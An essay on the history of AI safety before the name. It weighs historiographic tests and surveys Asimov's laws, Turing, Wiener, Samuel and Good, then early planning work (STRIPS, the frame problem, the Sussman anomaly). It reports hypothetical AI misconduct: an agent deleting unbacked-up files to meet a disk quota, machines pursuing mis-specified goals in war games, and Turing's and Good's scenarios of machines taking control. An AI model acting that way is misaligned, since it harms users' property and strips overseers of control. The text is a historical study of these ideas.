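# AI safety before the name: what planning, robotics and expert-systems research anticipated

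## What it takes for a field to exist before its name

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The name came into common use in the 2010s, but people had worried about dangerous intelligent machines for decades, and some had built programs and devices to make such machines less dangerous. Whether they were doing AI safety depends partly on the historical record and partly on what the term means.

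*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) shows why it is hard to say whether a field existed before its name. The paper describes a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. It asks how to define harm for such an agent, how the agent could avoid harm without an unmanageable amount of computation, and what it should do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm. A reader today would readily place the paper in AI safety. But Weld and Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington who worked on planning and software agents. The university, the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation funded them, and the safety literature they cited was a 1986 survey of software safety by Nancy Leveson. They wrote that it was an open question how "agent safety"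 related to Leveson's subject.

Much of the early work grew out of automated planning, expert systems and system safety. Automated planning is the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. The programmer specifies what must be true before each action can be taken and what the action changes. In the classical version, which Weld and Etzioni used, the program also has a complete description of the starting state, and only its own actions change the world.

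An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from rules and facts gathered from human specialists, such as rules that link symptoms to a diagnosis. A wrong conclusion becomes a safety matter when a doctor acts on it or the program controls equipment directly.

System safety is an engineering tradition that began outside AI. Its practitioners look for hazards in a whole system, including the people who operate it, and design those hazards out or control them.

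### Four tests

A concern, a technique, a community and a discipline can each exist before the field has a name. Showing that each existed requires different evidence, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another.

A concern is the easiest to establish. It takes a dated text, such as a short story, a lecture or a letter to a journal, in which someone identifies a harm and traces it to how an intelligent machine works or how people use it. Such a text shows that someone had the thought by then, but not that anyone acted on it, or even that the writer knew what acting on it would involve.

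To count as existing, a technique must be something another person could use or carry out, such as an algorithm, a protective device or a procedure for checking a set of rules. The evidence is a specification, a working program or a record of use. Purpose matters as well as function. A planning program may check whether one of its actions would undo the result of another only because the plan would otherwise fail. The same check can later be used to protect someone's files. The mechanism is then older than its use for safety, so the two need separate dates.

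A community exists when researchers build on one another's work. We would expect to find citations over several years between people who did not share an office or a supervisor, along with criticism, replies and improved versions of earlier methods. A single paper with a good bibliography is weak evidence of a community. Weld and Etzioni named earlier planning research that had touched on their problem, but they subtitled their paper "a call to arms", which suggests they did not think many people were already working on it. To show that a community existed, we would need evidence of how other researchers responded to the paper.

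A discipline adds institutions to the community: regular conferences or journals, training for newcomers, and funding for the subject itself rather than a neighbouring one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use "discipline" and "field" more loosely, for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who inquire into a subject, though they accept that some readers will reserve the term for communities with strong institutional recognition, such as their own departments. The stricter sense is more useful for history. A community can meet for years at other fields' conferences, and it can disappear when a few members change topic. Institutions make that less likely because they keep recruiting.

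The four need not appear in this order. Engineers can use a protective technique before anyone has written down a general worry about intelligent machines, and a funder can pay for a programme before its members have much to say to one another. System safety could also be a full discipline when hardly any of its practitioners worked on AI.

### What counts as AI safety

Before applying any of these tests, we need some idea of what the concern, technique or community is supposed to be about. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three answers to that question.

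Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, regardless of its method or the size of the harm. The field therefore includes work on biased algorithms and invasions of privacy as well as work on machines that might escape human control.

The narrower Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future, more capable systems. This includes existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Under the Engineering Conception, research counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Safety engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend measures to reduce the total risk.

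Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many researchers profess the Safety Conception but apply a narrower rival conception in their work. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and the operative concept, which determines how they actually sort cases. A research organisation can define AI safety as the prevention of harm from AI and still treat work on discrimination or misinformation as belonging to another field.

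The choice among the three changes the early history a good deal. Weld and Etzioni's paper easily qualifies under the Safety Conception, since its declared purpose was to prevent harm. So would an effort to stop a medical expert system from recommending a dangerous dose. A planning program's check for conflicts between its own actions would not qualify if its designer only wanted plans that worked, because the definition depends on the research's aim. Industrial robots raise another difficulty, because many early ones repeated a fixed series of movements. A fence around such a machine prevents harm from a robot, but not obviously from AI.

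Under the Engineering Conception, the fence looks more central, at least if the robot behind it has some claim to intelligence. So does a hazard analysis of a rule-based program that controls trains. A philosophical warning about machines with purposes of their own does not count, however prescient it may seem. Weld and Etzioni are a borderline case. Their examples of agents that cause harm by obeying orders could count as hazard identification, but they estimated no probabilities and took their method from planning research.

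The Catastrophic Conception reverses much of this. Under it, the warning counts as AI safety, but work on preventing deleted files and crushed fingers doesn't, unless someone can show that the remedy would carry over to far more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that present-day experiments need the same premise to count as work on future catastrophe. That premise is much harder to support for a program from 1994 than for a current language model.

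They prefer the Safety Conception, which they judge by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce harm. On unity, they observe that technical work on detecting abnormal inputs has little in common with philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, except that both aim to prevent harm from AI. They add that small and large harms often share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. On harm reduction, they argue that any narrower boundary excludes some useful projects and competent experts before anyone has weighed their merits.

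The authors answer two possible objections to a wide definition of AI safety, that it is empty and that it would draw effort away from the gravest dangers. They reply to the first that the definition excludes work that is not itself about preventing harm. Examples are work on whether an automated authority is legitimate, on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. They reply to the second that research on catastrophe would still come first wherever it promised the greatest reduction in harm. It would lose only its automatic priority, and they suspect that it would not always come first.

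The argument about harm reduction concerns how people should organise research now, so it has little bearing on what existed in 1985. The argument about unity is more relevant to the past, but it does not show that a field existed then, because a rule for deciding which projects belong to a field presupposes that there is one. Under the Safety Conception, two people's projects belong together if both tried to prevent harm from intelligent programs, even if the two had never heard of each other. The Safety Conception can therefore identify early concerns and techniques, but showing that there was a community requires other evidence, and on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account a field requires at least a community.

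They also claim that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, the name had a narrow meaning from the start, and engineers who worked on robot accidents had little reason to adopt it. Their evidence is a statement of purpose from one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which shows what an influential group thought but not how other early users understood the phrase.

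### The trouble with precursors

Retrospective labelling means describing past work by a name its authors did not use. Historians often do this, and some have warned at length about its risks.

The best-known warning in the history of political thought against crediting writers with later ideas comes from Skinner (1969), *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*. One example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of a sovereign people. Modern scholars debated whether he deserved credit for the doctrine of the separation of powers, a debate Skinner thought meaningless. The doctrine rests on an interpretation of how the Roman Republic became an Empire, and nobody proposed that interpretation until about two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius was adapting a passage of Aristotle that had nothing to do with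 political freedom. He could not have meant to contribute to an argument whose terms did not yet exist.

Skinner objected for the same reason to histories that praise one thinker for "anticipating" another or blame a thinker for falling short of a later doctrine. "Failing presupposes trying", he wrote. A planning researcher of the 1970s who said nothing about the values of machines had not tried and failed to solve a problem, because nobody had posed it.

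Asard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, classifies these errors using Skinner's names for them, and two bear directly on the early history of AI safety. Prolepsis is the mistake of reading a work's later significance back into its author's intention. It may be legitimate to call Locke a founder of liberalism and still wrong to say he set out to found it. Parochialism, in Skinner's sense, is the mistake of inferring influence from a chance similarity between two texts.

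Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science, made a similar argument about scientific discovery. He reports in *A Vital Rationalist* that a precursor is usually thought of as someone who went part of the way along a path that another person later followed to the end. The comparison works only if both were on the same path. Aristarchus of Samos proposed in antiquity that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus invoked his authority, but Canguilhem denies that this makes Aristarchus a precursor. Copernicus was constructing a whole rational system of the heavens, and the same statement plays a different role in a different system. A historian who wants to say that one researcher anticipated another must first show that they pursued "identical questions for identical reasons", with the same guiding concepts.

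Canguilhem also shows that national pride can drive the search. In 1858 Jeitteles, a professor of medicine at Olmütz, announced that his compatriot George Prochaska was the true founder of the theory of reflex movement and a credit to the Czech fatherland. He did not investigate whether the physiologists who later developed the theory had picked up Prochaska's ideas at second hand.

Few historians would accept all of this without reservation. Skinner even claimed that philosophy has no perennial problems, and his essay is still disputed. *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*, a collection that Adrian Blau edited for the British Academy in 2026, closes with Skinner's rejoinder. The warning also seems to apply more to doctrines than to techniques. An algorithm has inputs, outputs and stated assumptions, so one can compare an algorithm from 1994 with one from 2020 and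 check whether they compute the same thing. This can show that two methods are alike, but not why anyone wanted them or whether the later author had read the earlier one.

### Anticipation, influence and rediscovery

Anticipation, influence and independent rediscovery are three relations between earlier and later work that are easy to confuse. Anticipation is only a resemblance that an observer notices afterwards. Influence requires a route from the earlier work to the later, such as a citation, a teacher, a shared employer or reused code. In independent rediscovery, the resemblance is real, but the later researchers found the idea themselves.

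Rediscovery is common. Merton (1963), a sociologist of science, observed that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the fact that several people often make the same discovery, and added that the point was not to ask who said it first. Rediscovery is also hard to prove, because a researcher who doesn't cite earlier work may never have come across it, or may have absorbed it from a textbook that gave no source.

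Similar subject matter does not settle the question either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found clusters that resemble control theory, reliability engineering and computer security. It presents this as a strong reason to see AI safety as an extension of older safety practice, which is one of several rival accounts of the field's origin. The resemblance is good evidence that the problems overlap, but showing descent would require tracing what the researchers had read and where they had trained.

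Genetics is a well-documented case of a field that existed before its name. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but few people took them up. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns separately reported similar results, though historians still disagree about how much de Vries owed to reading Mendel. By then plant breeders and naturalists had held an international conference on hybridisation, in London in 1899. William Bateson suggested the word "genetics" in a letter of 1905 and proposed it publicly in 1906 at the third of these conferences, whose organisers put it in the title of the proceedings. The *Journal of Genetics* followed in 1910 and a Cambridge chair in 1912. Mendel's technique therefore came first, then a community of breeders, then the name, and then most of the institutions of a discipline.

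## 1942 to 1965: Asimov's laws, Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Histories of AI safety tend to begin with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. They mention Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, less often. Samuel had written the learning program that Wiener used as evidence for his warning, and in 1960 he published a refutation in the journal where the warning had appeared.

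### Asimov's laws and how they fail

Asimov began writing robot stories because he was tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its creator. He wanted robots that were ordinary products of engineering. In 1940 he and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out three laws for them, which first appeared in print in the story "Runaround" in 1942. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, gives the original wording, which amounts to this:

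- First Law: a robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
- Second Law: a robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's laws are strictly ranked, so even an urgent order can't justify injuring someone, and a robot can't disobey an order to protect itself. A robot choosing between two actions would first compare the harm to people. It would consider obedience only if the actions tied on harm, and its own survival only if they tied on both.

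In "Runaround", the laws act as forces of varying strength in the robot's brain. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the heat. One of them gives the order casually. The manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the model is expensive, and there is a chemical hazard around the selenium pool. The pull of the order stays constant while the push of the danger grows as Speedy approaches, so the robot circles the pool for hours at the distance where the two are equal. The First Law does not break the deadlock, because Speedy does not know that the men will die without the selenium. When they use chemicals to increase the danger, the robot settles at a new distance. Finally one of the men walks into the heat and puts his life at risk where Speedy can see him, and the First Law overrides the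 other two.

A strict ordering of the laws would have prevented the deadlock, but Speedy would then have been destroyed carrying out an order that nobody had said was urgent. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law to avoid that kind of loss.

Clarke, an information-technology consultant who treats the stories as thought experiments about a design, traces many of the failures in other stories to the meanings of words. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins the controls, because it is far stronger than the person who gave the order. A mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people what they want to hear. In a later novel, the robots realise that whoever designs a robot can decide which beings it will recognise as human. The First Law also leaves no room for acceptable risk, although almost anything a robot does may endanger someone. In Asimov's first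 robot story, a robot saves a girl from a tractor but knocks the breath out of her. A robot that refused to cause even a slight injury could not have saved her.

Asimov intended the laws to go wrong in these ways. He said they had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts for new stories. The resulting stories are an early and quite detailed record of how a short list of rules can fail.

### Turing's two broadcasts

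Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in two radio talks in 1951. In *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his suggestion that people might keep such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought humanity would still feel "greatly humbled".

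The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, describes a machine that learns from a schoolmaster, who has one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. Turing expected such machines to outstrip human powers before long. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel of 1872. He gave this outcome a single sentence at the end and proposed no safeguard. The talk was hard to obtain before a philosophy journal printed it in 1996, so few people working on computers in the 1950s or 1960s are likely to have read it.

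### Wiener's article in *Science*

Wiener, who taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. He gave a much fuller warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who believed this dismissed the danger because they assumed that humans would always be able to correct a machine.

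His first argument was that learning machines develop strategies their programmers did not foresee. The simplest game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up features of the position that results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures something about the position, such as the number of pieces gained or how freely the pieces can move, and each w is the weight the programmer gives it. The program plays the move with the highest score, and an opponent soon learns its pattern of play. A learning program also keeps a record of past games. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning, then resumes play with those weights.

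Wiener's evidence was the checkers (draughts) program Samuel had developed at IBM. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. In the abstract of his 1959 paper on the program, Samuel put the figure at 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He had given the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features, without knowing the right weights or even whether each feature should count for or against a position. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

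Wiener next imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch an attack in a push-button war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would change before anyone had gathered enough experience. It would have to learn from a war game whose rules for victory somebody had written. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including national survival. This could happen without any malfunction, because the error would lie in how the machine's makers had defined the score.

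Wiener then compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also completely obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could have both in full. He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their duller Roman masters. He wrote that as machines became more capable, the machine dominance Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

Wiener also argued that machines could cause harm by carrying out wishes literally, even without such a struggle for dominance. He drew this argument from folk tales and fiction in which magic grants exactly what someone asks for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation from the company after his son dies in factory machinery. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles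 before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. More generally, Wiener expected bad results whenever two very different agents worked together without fully communicating what the work was for. He warned that people who could not interfere with a machine once it had started "had better be quite sure" that they had given it the purpose they really desired.

That condition depends on his remaining argument, which concerned speed. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but they might do so only after it had finished, when criticism could no longer help. He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react, and to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no information about the position of his limbs. An operator may likewise have a working switch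 and still not know when to use it. This is a serious difficulty for Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments, since someone has to recognise those moments in time.

The arguments about purpose and speed support each other. A badly chosen goal may lead to nothing worse than wasted bottles if people can notice and correct it, but it becomes a disaster when the machine acts too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to intervene. Wiener therefore advised that human understanding should develop in step with the performance of the machines. At the end of the article, he applied a similar point to science, which develops so slowly that each scientist sees only a small part of the process. He urged scientists to use their full imagination to examine where new powers might lead, and to doubt that faster was always better.

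### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, only what people have put in comes out. In his view, its apparent intentions are either those its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as the machine.

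Samuel spoke with authority because he had written the checkers program himself. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a report for *Fortune* magazine, gives his position at length. He expected machines that learned from experience to be common within a few years, and he expected programs that would change their own rules, change the way they changed them, and design more powerful machines. But somebody would first have to show a machine how to do each of these things. However many levels of self-modification a programmer added, the chain would still begin with human instructions. The checkers program beat him because it had a perfect memory and worked quickly and accurately, and it used no knowledge beyond human reach.

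Samuel thought that understanding would also keep people in control. He argued that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the machine is to simulate, so more capable machines would require more capable makers. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In a 1962 article, *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

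Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on a calmer paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Drafts of his comments survive in an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. In them, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that it was ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". In one draft, Samuel accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

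### Why literal goals need no will

Samuel's reply does answer part of Wiener's article. Wiener's comparison with slavery and his reference to Butler both suggest a machine with interests of its own. One of his magical examples, the genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, acts from malice, which fits badly with an argument about literal-mindedness. If Wiener meant that clever machines would come to resent or outmanoeuvre their owners, Samuel could fairly ask where the motive would come from.

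In the bottle factory and the war game, however, the machine has no will and carries out its instructions exactly. Wiener therefore already assumes Samuel's claim that a machine pursues only the intentions "specified in advance." To answer him, Samuel needed to show that people reliably specify what they want, or that they would notice a mistake in time. He shows neither in the quoted passages of his refutation or in his later comments.

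In 1981 he even endorsed a sentence from Wiener's earlier paper that placed the danger of machines in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in an independent will. A badly written definition of victory, built into a machine, is one such shortcoming. By then the two men's positions differed less over what machines are than over who should take the blame, and the outcome is just as harmful if the blame falls on the programmer.

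Samuel's claim about understanding is more relevant, since a programmer who understood a machine thoroughly might foresee how its behavior would depart from the intended goal. His own program weakens the claim, because he did not know good weights and had to write a procedure to find them. He could inspect the weights afterwards, but Wiener had warned that this might be too late.

Yet Samuel's checkers program also gave Wiener less support than he needed. It was evidence that a machine can find strategies its author did not foresee, but not that a machine will pursue a badly chosen goal, because the rules of checkers define winning completely and winning was what Samuel wanted. Wiener had only stories and hypothetical cases to support the claim about badly chosen goals.

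The psychologist Ulric Neisser made a related point in the *Fortune* report without attributing any will to machines. He observed that people pursue many motives at once, whereas a computer works only on the problem it is given. He thought this did no harm in technical work, where the test of success is simple, but mattered a great deal in military, economic or moral decisions, where it is hard to specify what counts as a good answer.

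### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In a 1959 IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, and he proposed giving them "the aim of serving human beings". Jack Williamson had already explored where such an aim might lead in his story "With Folded Hands" (1947). As Muehlhauser (2012) describes it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI and catastrophe, machines under orders to serve people and guard them from harm end up controlling every part of human life.

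Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, also discussed the saying that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do, and thought it was becoming less convincing. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing triangle AOB with its own mirror image, BOA, and some of the programs' proofs were better than their programmers would have found. To the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. The same reply could be made to Samuel, since a missile can hit the wrong target without having a will. Good guessed that highly intelligent machines would arrive in 1978, and wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

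Good (1965) made his best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often leave out this condition, according to a Gizmodo article. They also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

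Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it raises a problem he did not solve. People could trust the explanation only if the machine was already docile, so somebody would have to make it at least that docile beforehand. Most of the paper's abstract concerns a theory of the brain that might help people build the machine.

### Concern, technique and community by 1965

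These texts clearly show that the concern existed. Wiener and Good in particular traced specific harms to how learning or self-improving machines would work. Samuel publicly disputed Wiener's argument on technical grounds.

Techniques are much harder to find. The brain that enforced Asimov's laws was fictional, and the laws do not define harm or explain how a robot could predict it. Weld and Etzioni took up both problems half a century later for a working planner. Turing's power switch was feasible, but he gave no procedure for deciding when to use it. Wiener set out conditions for using machines safely but gave no method for meeting them, and Good's single machine under the United Nations was a political proposal. Samuel's learning procedure was the only method that another programmer could use, and its purpose was to play better checkers. Burck reported that military and computer experts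 were studying the problems raised by the speed of machines, but named no project or result.

These writers drew on one another's work to some extent. Turing and Wiener both invoked Butler, and Good cited Turing's work on machine thinking and Samuel's on checkers. In another article in *Science*, which Burck summarises, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. But these writers exchanged warnings and objections, and none of them built on or improved a safeguard that another had proposed. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes Good as finding it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good was still asking in 1970 for someone to start an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people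 would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

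## 1969 to 1992: How planning programs came to reason about unwanted effects

Wiener had warned that a machine might cause harm by carrying out an instruction exactly, but he had no method for predicting the harm. Between 1969 and 1992, researchers in automated planning wrote programs that could work out what an action would change and whether the change would undo something that had to stay true. They added these checks because plans failed without them, and few of the researchers wrote about safety.

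### Shakey and STRIPS

Much of this research began with a robot called Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute in California developed between 1966 and 1972. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Shakey* as a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera and other sensors on top. It had no arm, but it could push large painted blocks around the half-dozen rooms it operated in. The name came from the way the camera shook when the robot moved.

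A program called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, worked out Shakey's plans. It stored the state of the world as a list of facts. In the notation of Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, ATR(a) means that the robot is at place a, and AT(B, b) means that object B is at place b. Each action has a description called an operator. The operator push(k, m, n), for pushing an object k from place m to place n, has three parts:

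- Precondition: ATR(m) and AT(k, m). The robot and the object must both be at m.
- Delete list: ATR(m) and AT(k, m). These facts stop being true.
- Add list: ATR(n) and AT(k, n). These facts become true.

To predict the result of a push, the program checks the precondition, removes the delete list from its facts and puts in the add list:

new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list

Every other fact carries over unchanged.

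Trying every sequence of operators would take far too long, so STRIPS works from the difference between the current state and the goal. A theorem-proving program tries to prove the goal from the facts. If the proof fails, STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list would help complete the proof. That operator's precondition becomes a new subgoal, and the process repeats until STRIPS reaches an operator it can apply immediately.

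Before they had finished the program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, worked through a small example. The robot is at a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The resulting plan has three steps:

1. Go from a to c.
2. Push C from c to b.
3. Push B from b to k.

The goal did not specify a destination for C, so the search left it open. The last step required the robot to be at b, and the program then filled in b as the place to push C. The plan therefore pushes C to b, where B still is. The operator has no entry for a collision, and the only general rule in the example is that one object cannot be in two places, so the model represents pushing C up to B and pushing C into B the same way.

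### What an operator leaves out

The convention that unlisted facts stay the same was a response to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969. They were trying to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. They could not complete the proof until they added a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number.

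The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty using two actions, painting an object and moving it. One rule gives the object's colour after painting, and another gives its position after moving. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, it does not follow in ordinary logic that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. The designer has to add statements that moving does not change colour and that painting does not change position. With M actions and N properties, this can take almost M × N extra statements, or nearly two thousand for twenty actions and a hundred properties.

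An earlier planner for the same robot, by Cordell Green, needed statements of this kind and might have to prove again, after each movement of the robot, that an object was still where it had been. Fikes and Nilsson avoided this by naming only the relations that an operator affects and assuming that all the others remained valid. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this the "STRIPS assumption" and admitted that their solution to the frame problem had been "vague and flawed". Nobody gave it a satisfactory formal basis for many years, but most research on automatic planning used their framework in the meantime.

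The assumption made planning practical, but it also meant that a planner could not account for any effect its designer had left out. Suppose a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it from a cupboard. If the operator changes only the position of the cup, the program will still list the spoon as being in the cupboard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show the problem with a common strategy, which is to update the facts an action obviously changes and leave the rest alone. The robot's goal did not involve a spoon, so nothing prompts the program to check for one.

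STRIPS could handle some indirect effects. If it had worked out from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, it stored that conclusion with the positions it depended on, and the conclusion no longer counted once either box moved. But this worked only for conclusions whose supporting facts were in the model. Researchers have since more or less solved the technical frame problem, so a designer can now state briefly that an action changes nothing beyond its listed effects, but this doesn't help if the designer has left an effect off the list by mistake.

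McCarthy and Hayes had noticed a related difficulty with preconditions. A plan to phone someone might fail because the page had been torn out of the telephone directory, the caller was blind, or the telephone system was out of order. They could add an exception for each case, but they could always think of more. They thought the impossibility of listing everything that might go wrong was an important problem for AI. They tentatively proposed letting a program conclude that an action would probably succeed unless it had information to the contrary.

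Shakey's actions often had results that differed from those in its plan, so its designers wrote a second program to monitor the plan as the robot carried it out. For each step, this program worked backwards from the goal and the preconditions of later steps to compute a "kernel", the set of facts that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. During execution, the monitor looked for the latest kernel that was true and continued from that point, which let it skip unnecessary steps and repeat failed ones. If no kernel was true, the system made a new plan.

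This was an early method for detecting when a machine's actions had gone wrong, but only in the sense that its plan might fail. Fikes and Nilsson explained that the predicted and actual states did not have to match exactly, since most aspects of a situation are irrelevant to a plan's success. If Shakey had displaced a box that the plan did not need, the monitor would not have reacted. The method also made no allowance for faulty sensor readings.

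### The Sussman anomaly

A plan can also fail even if the model is complete, because one of its steps undoes another. In the standard example, block C is on top of block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Allen Brown noticed the difficulty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1973, but it became known as the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose program had trouble with it.

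Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traced what STRIPS would do. It takes the two parts of the goal in order, as if the plan for one could simply follow the plan for the other:

1. Take C off A.
2. Put A on B.
3. Take A off B again, so that B is free to move.
4. Put B on C.
5. Put A on B.

The third step undoes the second. Starting with the other half of the goal is worse, because the program then puts B on C while C is still on A, and has to take both off to reach A. The best plan alternates between the two halves of the goal. It moves C to the table, puts B on C and then puts A on B.

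The five-step plan reaches the goal because the robot can repeat a step it has undone. This is not possible in some other problems, such as one Tate mentions in which a program has to swap the values in two storage registers. Copying the first value into the second register destroys the value that was there, and no later step can recover it unless an earlier one saved a copy. Tate had also studied a puzzle with keys and boxes in which such interactions would prevent a planner like STRIPS from finding any solution.

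The anomaly takes its name from work on HACKER, the subject of Gerald Sussman's doctoral thesis. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* presented HACKER as a program that improved with practice by keeping a library of procedures and writing a new one when none was suitable. A mechanism called protection recorded each goal the program had achieved and checked for actions that would violate that goal. In the three-block problem, HACKER would detect that clearing B violated the protected goal of having A on B, and would try the two halves of the goal in the opposite order, which produced another violation. As Tate describes it, HACKER would then allow the violation and end up with the same result as STRIPS.

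Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, used the violations to decide what to try next. When both orders failed, it moved the subgoal that had caused the conflict, clearing A, to the front. This produced the three-step plan after about two seconds of computing time. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, which first appeared in 1977, instead proposed making a plan for one goal and then modifying it until it achieved both.

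### Causal links and threats

HACKER remembered which goals it had achieved. In 1977 Tate introduced a more exact record in a planner called NONLIN. This record, now known as a causal link, contains an action that makes a condition true, the condition itself, and a later action that needs it:

producer —condition→ consumer

An action is a threat to a link if it would make the link's condition false and the plan's ordering allows it to happen between the producer, which makes the condition true, and the consumer, which relies on it.

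Causal links are most useful in planners that leave the order of actions open for as long as possible. Earl Sacerdoti built an early one, NOAH, in the mid-1970s. A plan in such a system consists of actions, constraints on their order and, in later versions, causal links. It begins with two artificial actions, a "start" that produces all the initial facts and an "end" whose conditions are the goals. The planner then adds actions and links until every condition has an action that produces it and no link is threatened.

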